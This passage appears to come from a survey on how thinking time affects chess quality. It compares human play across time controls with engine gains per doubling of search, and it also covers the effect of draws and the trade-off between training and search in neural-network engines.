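| Low | 36% | 65% |

Unlimited time to think had done little to help clinicians who didn't know the answers. Time to read helped far more, since those under the least time pressure improved by 29 points and those under the most by only 10. Reading can correct errors that thinking would not, if someone has published the answer and the clinician has time to find it.

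## 2013 to 2026: what large records of timed human games show

Early studies of hurried masters mostly compared two speeds in small collections of games. By 2013, engines on ordinary computers were hundreds of rating points stronger than the world champion, so researchers could use them to grade every move in thousands of games. Online servers also recorded how long players spent on each move, and websites that broadcast professional tournaments did the same for grandmasters at the board. These records let researchers estimate how much quality of play people lose at several speeds. They are easy to misread, however, because players decide how long to think about each move.

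### How much people lose at faster speeds

Kenneth Regan's intrinsic performance ratings, which express the quality of a player's moves on the Elo scale, give the most direct estimates. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025), Regan puts the loss from faster play at 240 points in rapid games (15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move) and 575 points in blitz games (3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move), each with a margin of error of about 25 points. The table converts these figures to points per halving of time, starting from the usual classical control of 150 minutes for 60 moves.

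| Change of speed | Minutes for 60 moves | Halvings of time | Points lost | Points per halving |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical to rapid | 150 to 25 | 2.6 | 240 | 93 |
| Classical to blitz | 150 to 5 | 4.9 | 575 | 117 |
| Rapid to blitz, by subtraction | 25 to 5 | 2.3 | 335 | 144 |

Each doubling of time therefore adds about 144 points between 5 and 25 minutes but only about 93 between 25 and 150 minutes, so on these figures people get diminishing returns.

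The size of the decline is uncertain. Classical games allow from 120 to 210 minutes, and a starting point of 120 would raise the lower figure from 93 to 106. Regan's estimates for rapid chess also vary. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) gives a preliminary loss of 280 to 290 points for the World Rapid Championships, which use the same 15 minutes plus 10 seconds. A loss of 285 points would make the gains 125 points per doubling below 25 minutes and 110 above, too close to tell apart given the margins of error.

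Even the lower figures are about as large as the 70 to 100 points that Stockfish gained per doubling of thinking time in games of a few minutes. This is evidence against the idea that masters rely so heavily on recognition that hurrying barely hurts them. Kasparov's exhibitions had suggested a loss of only 23 to 52 points per halving, but they involved one exceptional player.

Regan also found a loss of 200 to 210 points in the Melody Amber tournaments in Monaco, the series in which Chabris and Hearst had counted grandmasters' blunders. Those players had 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, about 2.1 halvings of the classical time, so they lost nearly 100 points per halving. The increase in large blunders would explain only about 25 points of the total loss. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the loss came from smaller mistakes, as Gobet's remark about how top players lose games suggests.

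### Carlsen's rapid tiebreak

Some players' move quality seems to drop much less than average when they have less time. When Magnus Carlsen defended his world title against Fabiano Caruana in 2018, all twelve classical games were drawn. Carlsen then won all three games of a rapid tiebreak, played with about a quarter of the usual time. Caruana's tiebreak moves corresponded to a rating of 2575, and a drop of that size is typical for rapid chess. Carlsen's corresponded to 2945, which was higher than both his official rating and his level in the classical games. Regan had also found no drop in the rapid tiebreak of Carlsen's previous title match.

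The estimate of 2945 has a margin of error of 190 points, or two standard errors. If Carlsen had lost the usual 200 points, he would have played at about 2630, more than three standard errors below the estimate, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, people noticed this match because it was so one-sided, and easy wins tend to inflate the winner's figures. A reader suggested that Carlsen's moves looked better because his opponent was also short of time. Regan agreed that easy wins often have this effect, but thought that Caruana had put up reasonable resistance. Carlsen had also won world championships in rapid and blitz, so he may be much better than most grandmasters at playing quickly.

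### Playing the same engine fast and slow

Official ratings can't confirm Regan's estimates, because players earn their blitz ratings against opponents who are also playing fast. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, played a series of games at 3 minutes plus 1 second a move in which it gave its opponents a large material advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) calculates the engine's level as about 2614 from the opponents' official classical ratings and 2582 from their official blitz ratings. Both numbers describe the same games, so the opponents' blitz ratings must have been about 32 points lower on average than their classical ones. That difference is far smaller than the 575-point loss from fast play that Regan measured.

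An unchanging engine is a better measure, because people who play worse in blitz will score fewer points against it. A modern engine at full strength beats everyone at any speed, so it has to start without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares results at two speeds for a version that plays without a rook.

| | Blitz, 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Classical, 90 minutes + 30 seconds |
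|---|---:|---:|
| Games | 59 | 31 |
| Opponents' average rating | 2714 | 2166 |
| Engine's share of the points | 75% | 71% |
| Rating needed to break even with the engine | 2909 | 2321 |

A player needed to be 588 points stronger to match the engine in blitz than in classical chess. The classical players had 24 times as long, or 4.6 doublings of thinking time, so each doubling was worth about 128 points. This is close to Regan's estimate, but it is based on game results rather than move quality. The difference in method matters because Regan's scale comes from classical games, and he finds that fast chess changes the balance between positional judgement and tactical accuracy.

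With so few games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 97 to 160 points per doubling. The engine also scored almost equally well at both speeds, so nearly the whole estimate comes from the difference in rating between the two groups of opponents, and more games would not fix this. The blitz players were among the world's top fifty, while many of the classical players were below master level. If rating matters less than usual when one side starts a rook ahead, the true effect of speed is smaller than the estimate. But the engine may also have played better with more time in the classical games, which would hide part of what the people gained.

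Other matches against handicapped engines give less clear results. In the 2026 challenge, Leela Chess Zero performed more than 100 points better at the faster speeds. But people played most of the slower games after practising in the faster ones, so some of their improvement in the slower games may have come from experience.

The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes a month of online games in which Leela played without a knight. It scored 92% in bullet (the fastest online games), 92% in blitz and 93% in rapid. If people had gained 144 rating points from even one extra doubling of thinking time in rapid, the engine's score should have fallen to about 83%. However, only 61 of the 1,123 games were rapid, and people chose their own speed, so weaker players may have preferred the slower games. A better test would have the same people play an engine many times at each speed.

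### Why long thinks go with bad moves

Within a single game, the moves that players spend more time on tend to be worse. Regan grouped moves from two 2024 tournaments, the World Senior Team Championship and the World Cadet Championships, by how long players spent on them. The senior players in his sample had ratings between 2000 and 2200, and the cadets, all in the under-eight sections, had an average rating of 1596.

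| Time spent on the move | Quality of the seniors' moves | Quality of the under-eights' moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| At most 10 seconds | 3235 | 2860 |
| At most 30 seconds | 2860 | 2170 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 1460 | 650 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 1235 | 465 |
| 15 minutes or more | 1410 | 700 |

The small children in the table have world championship ratings for moves made within ten seconds because, like the world champions, they moved quickly in easy positions and slowly in hard ones. The intrinsic performance rating is meant to allow for the difficulty of each position, but its measure of difficulty is based on an engine's evaluations, which evidently miss much of what makes a position hard for a person.

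The pattern again reversed under time pressure. With three minutes or less on the clock, the seniors played at about 1540, compared with 2175 over all their moves. This drop of about 635 points is more than twice the estimate's margin of error of 280 points.

In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), the economists Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter found the same pattern among professionals. They examined 80,359 moves from classical tournament games between players rated at least 2500, leaving out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often know by heart. They used Stockfish to determine the best move in each position, and the players found it 56.5% of the time. The players spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a move and almost 64 minutes on the longest.

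For each extra minute players spent on a move, their chance of finding the best move was 2.3 percentage points lower. The analysis compared moves by the same player in the same game, so weaker players being slower can't explain the result. It also controlled for the move number and for which side stood better.

Sunde and colleagues found that players with 30 more minutes left on the clock were about 2 percentage points more likely to find the best move, when they compared moves that had taken equally long in positions of similar measured difficulty. The unadjusted result was again misleading, as players with 30 more minutes left were about 6 points less likely to find the best move. Players with more time left take longer over their moves, and they take longest over the hard ones.

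### Separating time from difficulty

In an earlier analysis of more than 100,000 moves, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), the economists Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners used two engines to allow for the difficulty of each position. An engine of roughly human strength chose a move in each position from the real games, and a much stronger engine graded both that move and the human's. A position that is hard for everyone should make both moves worse, so the difference between their grades is a better measure of the player's own performance.

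By this standard, professionals played worse when they had less time left. Yet their faster moves were still better than their slower ones, even though the faster moves differed more often from the weaker engine's choice. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that players move quickly when experience gives them a sound intuition that the engine lacks. This method controls only for difficulty that people and engines share.

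Their latest paper measures difficulty more directly and adds faster games. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter use about 217,000 moves from classical, rapid and blitz games that professionals played face to face. They measure three things that could make a decision harder:

- how little time the player has left
- how many positions Stockfish must examine to search to a fixed depth, which reflects the complexity of the position
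- how much better the best move is than the second best, since a small difference makes the best move harder to identify

The table shows how the chance of finding the best move changes, in percentage points, with each extra minute.

| | Classical | Rapid | Blitz |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extra minute spent, before allowing for the three measures | −2.3 | −13.4 | −66.6 |
| Extra minute spent, after allowing for them | −1.8 | −10.8 | −55.0 |
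| Extra minute left on the clock, after allowing for the other factors | +0.08 | +0.6 | +2.2 |

The blitz figures are so large because a minute is a big share of a blitz game. Sunde and colleagues also sorted the moves in each time control into ten groups by thinking time instead. Quality fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, by similar amounts in classical, rapid and blitz, so a few very obvious moves can't explain the pattern.

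The three measures account for only about a fifth of the link between long thinks and worse moves. Sunde and colleagues think most of the rest reflects difficulty that players feel but an engine doesn't detect. To measure more of this difficulty, they used Maia, a program trained to predict human moves without searching ahead. People were more likely to find the best move when Maia's choice was close to it, which suggests Maia captures part of what people find hard. After they allowed for this, longer thinks still went with worse moves.

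A version of the drift-diffusion model can explain this without assuming that thinking makes decisions worse. In this version, people don't know in advance how much the options differ in value. A player who sees a clear favourite after ten seconds has probably found a good move and stops. One who still has no favourite after ten minutes has reason to suspect that more thought won't help, and may choose on weaker evidence.

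The figures for time left on the clock come closer to the effect of having more time, but they don't measure it either. More time helps mainly by letting players think longer, and this comparison excludes that benefit because it holds the time spent on the move constant. The positions may also differ in difficulty. If two players each spend three minutes on a move, one with an hour left and the other with five minutes, the second player's position was probably harder, because a player that short of time probably wouldn't spend three minutes on an ordinary position. The benefit in the last row may therefore partly reflect easier positions. Comparing whole games at different speeds, as Regan did, is a safer way to estimate the total value of extra time.

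Long thinks may also prevent large errors, which a count of best moves doesn't measure. In the world championship games that Vidulich and Tsang studied, players made the fewest errors on moves that took less than a minute, but these errors were the largest, averaging more than a pawn. On slower moves, players may have used the extra time to rule out large errors in positions where they couldn't find the best move.

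### Difficulty, skill and time as predictors of mistakes

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied positions with at most six pieces, counting kings and pawns, to avoid relying on an engine's evaluations. Computers have solved all of these positions by working backwards from the end of the game, so a database called a tablebase gives the result of perfect play after every legal move. A move counts as a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

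Anderson and colleagues took 24.6 million such decisions from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play each other, and another 880,000 from games between leading players. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move can make those worse. Each player in the online games had three minutes. Some positions appeared thousands of times, so the researchers could compare different people facing the same choice.

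They measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders, or "blunder potential". If two of a player's five legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 40%. This crude measure predicted mistakes better than either the player's rating or the time left. *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* (Collins, 2016) reports that one more blunder among five possible moves raised the error rate about as much as a 600-point drop in rating. The time left made essentially no difference unless it was less than ten seconds.

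Moving from blitz to classical chess could still make a substantial difference. No one in the online sample had more than three minutes for the whole game, and positions with six pieces usually arise near the end, when most of that time has gone. Thinking time therefore varied too little in the data to predict much, even if it would matter over a wider range. These endings also often have few legal moves, so finding a good one may depend on whether the player already knows the right method. A tablebase also treats all drawing moves as equal, though some make it much harder for the opponent to hold the draw.

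*Nonlinear amplification of human decision errors under time pressure and positional ambiguity*, a 2026 preprint, instead found that time pressure was the most influential predictor of blunders in elite blitz. It covers 39,922 positions from online games by seven elite players. Its statistical model used the time left and Stockfish's evaluations to predict blunders. Given a blunder and a move that wasn't one, the model would assign the higher risk to the blunder about 81% of the time.

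The preprint's title refers to an interaction between time pressure and ambiguous positions, which together produced more blunders than expected from their separate effects. The interaction was small compared with those two large effects. At an ambiguity level of 300 centipawns and with very little time left, it raised the risk of a blunder by about 5.1% beyond the two effects multiplied together. For example, if lack of time doubled the risk and ambiguity tripled it, the combined risk would be about 6.3 times as high instead of 6.

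The preprint's measure of ambiguity is also debatable. It treats a large difference in engine evaluation as a sign of ambiguity, whereas Sunde and colleagues treat a large difference between the two best moves as a sign that the best move stands out. If the preprint uses the same difference, blunders become more likely partly by definition, because at a difference of 300 centipawns every move except the best is worse by the equivalent of at least three pawns.

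The two rankings are compatible because the factor that best predicts mistakes depends on which factor varies most in the games studied. Anderson and colleagues compared amateurs of very different strength in simple endings. The preprint compares seven players of similar strength in full games, where the time left may fall from minutes to seconds.

### When to stop thinking

Players have a fixed amount of time for the whole game, so a minute spent on one move leaves less for the others. They should think longer only when doing so is likely to improve the current move more than it worsens later ones. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues tested whether people do this, using 12.49 million games from Lichess. The games were played at eleven speeds, from one minute a game to half an hour plus 20 seconds a move.

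To estimate the benefit of thinking, they had Stockfish choose a move after searching one ply deep and again after a search of about 15 plies. The shallow choice stands for a player's first impression and the deep one for the result of careful thought. They then used the deep search to evaluate both moves:

ΔU = U(deep choice) − U(shallow choice)

Here U is the estimated chance of winning from the position, ignoring the clock. If both searches choose the same move, ΔU is zero and thinking brings no benefit. In one of the paper's examples, the shallow search chooses to capture a pawn with the queen, but the deep search finds that this allows a forced checkmate, so ΔU is close to 1.

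At every speed, people spent longer on positions where the benefit, ΔU, was higher. As ΔU rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to ΔU somewhat more closely, but the correlation was weak for everyone, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 within a single game.

One reason is that players can't know in advance what they will find. Their first idea may be the best move, but they might need several minutes to check that the alternatives are worse. Russek and colleagues therefore calculated an *expected* benefit, which is high when several moves look similar and a deeper search could change their order. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. People even spent longer when the expected benefit was high but the actual benefit was zero, so the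 extra time only confirmed the move they would have played anyway.

The cost of thinking depends on the clock. Russek and colleagues counted how often players won from each combination of time left, T, and chance of winning on the board, U. They called this share V(T, U). Spending t seconds on a thought that improves the position by ΔU is worthwhile if

V(T − t, U + ΔU) ≥ V(T, U)

Suppose that players with an even position and two minutes left win half their games, so V(120, 0.50) is 0.50. A player could spend 30 seconds to find a move that raises U to 0.60. If players with 90 seconds left and a U of 0.60 win 56% of their games, the thought is worth the time. If it would raise U only to 0.51, and players in that situation win 47%, it's better to move at once. (These numbers are made up.)

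In the real games, the disadvantage of using time grew faster than the time used, and the same number of seconds hurt players more when they had less time left. A player who followed the rule would therefore think longer in important positions, but not in proportion to the benefit. People's thinking times followed the same general pattern, but they did not speed up enough as their clocks ran down. They were also slowest in the middle of the game, whereas a player following the rule would take longest early on. Russek and colleagues suspect this is because many players had already decided on their opening moves.

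The method assumes that thinking reveals the right move, because it relies on a 15-ply Stockfish search, which is stronger than a grandmaster. A player who lacks the knowledge to find that move may gain almost nothing from thinking, even where ΔU is large. The rule also treats thinking as a single step that a player takes or skips, but people can stop thinking at any point.

Still, the rule suggests why the first halvings of thinking time might hurt people's play less than later ones. A player with less time can first skip the thoughts least likely to change a move, such as a last check of an obvious choice. After that, any further cut takes time from positions where thinking matters. This fits Regan's estimates, in which each halving hurts play more between rapid and blitz than between classical and rapid.

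## 2017 to 2026: neural networks and engines close to perfect play

People gained roughly 100 rating points or more from each doubling of their time. Engines can play at a far wider range of speeds, and testers have measured one program over twelve successive doublings. When it could examine only a few thousand positions a move, the next doubling added about 300 points. The best engines, with several seconds a move, gain 15 to 50 points per doubling in ordinary tests. This decline is partly real, because engines that hardly make mistakes have little left to improve, and partly due to draws, which hide improvements.

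### Twelve doublings in a row

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos matched copies of the engine Houdini 3 against each other, with one limited to a fixed number of positions per move and the other to twice that number. The last column applies the Elo formula only to the decisive games.

| Positions per move | Games | Drawn | Gain per doubling | Gain without draws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
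| 2,000 to 4,000 | 5,000 | 16% | 303 | 416 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 5,000 | 18% | 280 | 399 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 5,000 | 23% | 237 | 357 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 5,000 | 27% | 208 | 329 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 5,000 | 33% | 179 | 305 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 5,000 | 38% | 156 | 287 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 2,000 | 43% | 136 | 268 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 2,000 | 47% | 134 | 294 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 2,000 | 51% | 115 | 273 |
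| 1 to 2 million | 1,000 | 57% | 93 | 247 |
| 2 to 4 million | 1,000 | 61% | 79 | 223 |
| 4 to 8 million | 1,000 | 64% | 78 | 247 |

Searching 4,096 times as much added almost 2,000 points, but the last doubling added only a quarter as much as the first. Most of the drops in gain from one doubling to the next are too large to be due to chance. The exceptions are the drop from 136 to 134 and the drops among the last three figures, which each have a margin of error of about 13 points.

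Laskos summed up the results in a rule of thumb. If N is the number of positions examined per move,

gain per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

The rule gives a gain of 313 points at 2,000 positions and 78 at 4 million. Under this rule, the gains shrink fast enough that even infinitely many doublings would add a finite number of points, so a player's rating has a ceiling. Laskos used a slightly different curve and put the ceiling at about 4,870 on a well-known engine rating list. Another forum member, Ajedrecista, added up the gains from the rule of thumb and got between 4,540 and 4,590. Both curves fit the measured matches well, so the data can't determine the ceiling to within 300 points.

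Other testers have found similar declines. The table lists the gain from each doubling they tested, from the fastest games to the slowest.

| Engine | Range of speeds | Games per match | Gains per doubling |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Komodo 9.3 | 0.2 to 50 seconds a move | 3,000 | 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59, 51 |
| Stockfish 8 | 4,300 to 17.5 million positions a move | about 1,000, later 100 | 335, 201, 277, 86, 175, 53, 67, 108, 35, 28, 20, 14 |
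| Stockfish 9 | 15 seconds to 40 minutes for 40 moves | 1,000, later 100 | 109, 94, 83, 66, 46, 52, 45 |

The Komodo results, which fastgm reported in the 2016 thread *Doubling of time control*, are the most reliable at slow speeds. The slowest match took about 5,700 hours of computing, or nearly eight months on one processor core. fastgm also recorded Komodo's average search depth, which rose from 15 plies in the fastest games to 30 in the slowest. Each doubling of the time control added between 1.6 and 2 plies. The last doubling added about as much depth as the first, but it improved Komodo's results much less.

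The Stockfish 8 figures, from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, fluctuate even where the matches had 1,000 games. At the slow end, where each match had only 100 games, the margins of error are roughly 20 to 40 points, too wide to distinguish a gain of 14 from one of 35. These four gains also look too low, since the next version, Stockfish 9, gained at least 45 points from every doubling tested. The openings may be the reason. The example command in the post doesn't specify any, and games that all begin from the normal starting position tend to produce many draws.

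*Experiments*, a page on the programmer Ed Schröder's website, reports gains of 46, 52 and 45 points for Stockfish 9 in the slowest matches. These matches had only 100 or 200 games, too few to show whether the gain levelled off or kept falling slowly.

All these engines played copies of themselves, which could exaggerate the value of time. Laskos tested this by giving Komodo 5 between half a second and four seconds a move against Houdini 3, which always had one second. According to *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Komodo's three doublings added 107, 93 and 81 Elo points. Komodo 9.3 had gained an average of about 115 per doubling against itself at similar speeds. The versions differ, but the comparison suggests that self-play exaggerates the gain by perhaps a fifth and does not cause the gains to shrink with each doubling.

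### Strong engines have less left to gain

In 2021 Schröder ran time-odds matches with eleven engines of very different strength. Each engine played a copy of itself that had twice as long per move. These are five of the engines, with their approximate ratings on Schröder's own list.

| Engine | Rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Drawn at 8 to 16 seconds |
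|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 92% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 53% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

Fruit gained about as much from the last doubling of thinking time as from the first, so gains don't shrink simply because thinking times are long. Stockfish 14 gained much less from the same amounts of time. The value of a doubling therefore depends heavily on how well the engine already plays.

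The number of games fell from 1,000 in Stockfish 14's fastest match to 250 in its slowest. Its gains of 15 and 24 points have margins of error of about 10 and 14 points, so the apparent recovery from 15 to 24 is probably chance. Stockfish 14 did gain more from the two faster doublings of thinking time than from the two slower ones, and both this difference and Dragon's fall from 52 to 24 points are too large to be chance. Fruit's slowest match has a margin of error of about 30 points, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected.

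John Kominek compared five versions of Stockfish in the November 2025 thread *The future of computer chess*. He limited the number of positions each copy could examine and measured how its rating rose as the limit increased. The largest gain from doubling the limit once was 100 points for version 1.31, 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16. The newest version gained most when it could examine very few positions. Better programs thus gain more from their first moments of search, then gain less as they approach the top of the rating scale.

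Kominek attributes the rating ceiling to the limited length of chess games. Once two engines make only about one mistake in 1,000 moves, most of their games contain no decisive mistake and end in draws. If a game lasted a million moves, even such rare mistakes would decide it, and ratings could keep rising. The ceiling also depends on the openings. Kominek puts it near 4,000 for his test, which used 324 rearranged starting positions, and thinks 4,500 is reasonable for openings that favour one side.

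In March 2026, Blass (2026) went further in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, writing that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubling their speed. Another forum member replied that, if so, their thinking time could be halved repeatedly without making them weaker. The reply does not quite refute Blass, because the gain from doubling speed could be near zero in slow games and large in fast ones.

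A 2023 test by the Stockfish project is evidence against Blass's impression for one-minute games. When the testers switched off a shortcut in the engine's calculations, Stockfish examined 46% fewer positions a second and lost 68 points, which is equivalent to about 76 points for a full doubling of speed. The test used unbalanced openings, so Blass's impression may come largely from games that began level.

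Blass also invented a game in which extra time wouldn't help, for a different reason. The engines play 20 moves, and the winner depends on whether the number of possible continuations is odd or even, which takes 24 hours to calculate. An engine with two hours would do no better than an engine with one, even though both would play far from perfectly. Extra time helps in chess because even a partial search gives useful information about which move is better.

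### How much of the decline comes from draws

In the Houdini matches, the gain from doubling thinking time fell by 74% between the first doubling and the last. With draws excluded it still fell by 41%, whereas it should not have fallen at all if draws were only hiding a constant improvement. Stockfish 14's slowest match has too few decisive games for this method, since a score of 53.4% with 89% draws means only about 22 wins and 5 losses.

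The Stockfish project has a better measure, based on the pair of games that two engines play from each opening. If one engine wins with the better side and draws with the worse, it wins the pair by 1.5 to 0.5. The project then compares the pairs each engine won:

lead = 100 · log10((2A + B) / (2C + D))

A is the number of pairs the first engine won 2–0, and B is the number it won 1.5–0.5. C and D are the corresponding numbers for its opponent.

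In one match with a minute a game, Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 from ordinary openings. It won 1,196 pairs by 2–0 and 12,279 by 1.5–0.5, and lost 131 by 0.5–1.5. The other 22,234 pairs were level. The ratio is 14,671 to 131, or 112, which gives a lead of 205 on this scale. The ordinary Elo formula gives a lead of only 72 points because so many games were draws. (Points on the two scales are not equivalent.)

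The project also gave Stockfish 14 up to eight times as much time as Stockfish 17. The table shows how much Stockfish 14's results improved when its time was multiplied by eight, starting from ten-second games and from one-minute games. Each match had 71,680 games, so chance has little effect on the figures.

| Measure | Starting from 10 seconds | Starting from 60 seconds | Decline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
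| Elo, ordinary openings | 123 | 64 | 48% |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 183 | 118 | 36% |
| Game pairs, ordinary openings | 193 | 157 | 19% |
| Game pairs, unbalanced openings | 202 | 171 | 15% |

On ordinary openings, the value of the extra time seems to fall by half when measured in Elo, but only by about a fifth when measured with game pairs. Draws therefore account for more than half of the apparent decline over this range. The two game-pair results nearly agree, although the openings produced very different numbers of draws, which is a good reason to trust them more than the Elo figures. They still show a decline of 15% to 19%, so Stockfish 14's returns do diminish, but much more slowly than its rating suggests.

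The same problem affects older claims about the limits of extra thinking time. In 2013 Laskos expected the gain per doubling to keep falling towards zero. In 2020 he withdrew his general statements about it in *Doubling of time control*, because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating system treats draws. He added that an engine that never made a theoretical mistake might rank below imperfect ones in a tournament, because it could draw against weak opponents whom a trickier engine would beat.

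### When a better program is worth more than time

The matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 also show how much extra time a weaker program needs to match a stronger one. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The project calls these figures the equivalent time odds.

The first figure comes from the match results. With six times as much thinking time, Stockfish 14 was 7 points behind on unbalanced openings and 5 ahead on ordinary ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the one-minute matches stopped at eight times as much thinking time, with Stockfish 14 still 46 points behind on unbalanced openings. If it kept gaining at about the same rate, another doubling would bring it level by the game-pair measure.

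One can work out why the odds grow by dividing the newer engine's lead by the older engine's gain per doubling. On unbalanced openings and in game-pair points, this gives

- in ten-second games, 185 / 67 = 2.8 doublings, or about 7 times the time
- in one-minute games, 221 / 57 = 3.9 doublings, or about 15 times the time

Stockfish 17 had a larger lead in the slower games, and each further doubling of thinking time helped Stockfish 14 less. At longer thinking times, a weaker program therefore needs more extra time to make up the difference. Better programming can also save time instead of improving the moves. When it announced version 17, the Stockfish project told users of version 14 that they could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality.

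Kominek's earlier tests seem to suggest the opposite. In *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022), he compared Stockfish 15's neural network with its older, hand-written evaluation function. The engine was much stronger with the network when it could examine few positions per move, but the two versions had nearly equal ratings at 256 million positions per move. He concluded that the network helps Stockfish find good moves sooner but does not raise its maximum strength much.

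Nearly equal ratings may only mean that both versions were strong enough to draw. When games on ordinary openings were lengthened from ten seconds to one minute, Stockfish 17's Elo lead over Stockfish 14 shrank from 108 to 72 points, while its game-pair lead grew from 155 to 205. Kominek's result shows that more time can make up for a worse evaluation in games that start level, but not that the moves become equally good.

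Ratings from 2026 show the same compression. Computer Chess Index (2026) tests Stockfish on ordinary openings and puts version 18 ahead of version 8 by 521 points in eight-second games but only 348 in one-minute games. It gives versions 17.1 and 18 the same rating at one minute. The Stockfish project's tests found that version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Later in the year, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18. Engines are therefore still improving, but one has to choose the openings carefully to see it.

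### Training in place of search

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero used its thinking time differently from Stockfish, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's about 70 million. It used a large neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. AlphaZero trained this network by playing itself, starting with only the rules of chess.

AlphaZero could afford so few because it chose them carefully, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It explored one line at a time, and at each turn in the line followed the move with the highest value of

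Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found for a move, and P is how promising the network rated the move before any search. N counts the visits to the current position and n the visits to the move, while c controls how much the program explores. The program tries moves that look promising early, but the second term shrinks each time it tries one, so it moves on to others unless the results are good. At the end of each line, the network evaluates the new position and the program updates the averages for the moves that led to it.

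AlphaZero's developers reported that its strength grew faster with thinking time than Stockfish's. In the fuller version of their work, published in 2018, AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's time, which challenged the belief that chess programs needed to examine enormous numbers of positions. But not every network engine seemed to gain more from extra time than Stockfish did. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling*, found that Leela Chess Zero, built on the same principles as AlphaZero, was far stronger than Stockfish at very short times, but thought, partly on the basis of other people's tests, that Stockfish gained more from longer ones.

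In September 2020, Stockfish 12 combined the two approaches by adding a small neural network to its fast alpha-beta search. A move changes only a few pieces, so Stockfish updates only the affected parts of the calculation instead of running the whole network again. This is the shortcut the testers switched off in 2023. Computer Chess Index puts version 12 between 90 and 168 points above version 11, with the largest difference in the fastest games.

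In 2021 Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and let them search for different amounts of time. Programs with ten times as much training needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, and this held until they needed almost no search. Hex can't end in a draw, so the result avoids the problem that draws cause for chess ratings. Training happens once but search happens on every move, so the trade is attractive for a program that will make many decisions.

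In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Anian Ruoss built a chess network that chose moves without search. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples, and trained the network, with up to 270 million parameters, to predict the evaluations. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It could therefore beat nearly everyone without searching during play, but its training data had required an enormous amount of search by Stockfish.

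Search still improves such a network. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) trained one with only 3.45 million parameters and rated it against Stockfish at several strengths.

| Lines explored per move | Time per move | Rating | Margin of error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 2 milliseconds | 2448 | – |
| 800 | 1.3 seconds | 2734 | 76 |
| 1,600 | 1.9 seconds | 2780 | 82 |
| 3,200 | 3.8 seconds | 2839 | 76 |
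| 6,400 | 7 seconds | 2903 | 82 |
| 12,800 | 14 seconds | 2967 | 115 |

The first 800 lines added 286 points, and each doubling after that added about 58 on average. Alsakka calls this a steady gain, but the margins of error are larger than the gain from any single doubling, so the gain per doubling could be rising or falling. In the same project, doubling the size of the network had no clear effect, while eight times as much training data added about 90 points. At this scale, more search improved the program more efficiently than a larger network did.

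Alsakka also shows that a noisy rating can easily mislead. One modified search seemed to play as well as the original while running 4.8 times faster. In thousands of games against the original, it was about 200 points weaker when both searched the same number of lines, and no better when both had the same amount of time.

### Eight threads or eight times as long

In the one-minute games described earlier, Stockfish gained 218 points from eight times as much thinking time and 179 from eight threads. Each figure comes from 1,000 games and has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the extra time helped more than the extra threads, by somewhere between 18 and 60 points. According to *SMP SF Formula*, both matches were played before Stockfish had a neural network.

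The project also compared the two directly. In ten-second games, eight threads beat one by 327 points, but with eight times as long, the single thread beat the eight threads by 66. Adding these figures puts the gain from eight times the time at about 393 points, of which the eight threads achieved 83%. This was equivalent to giving one thread about 5.6 times as long, close to the 5.5 from the one-minute games. In *SMP SF Formula*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, writes that 5 would once have been a normal figure for eight threads and 6 would be very good.

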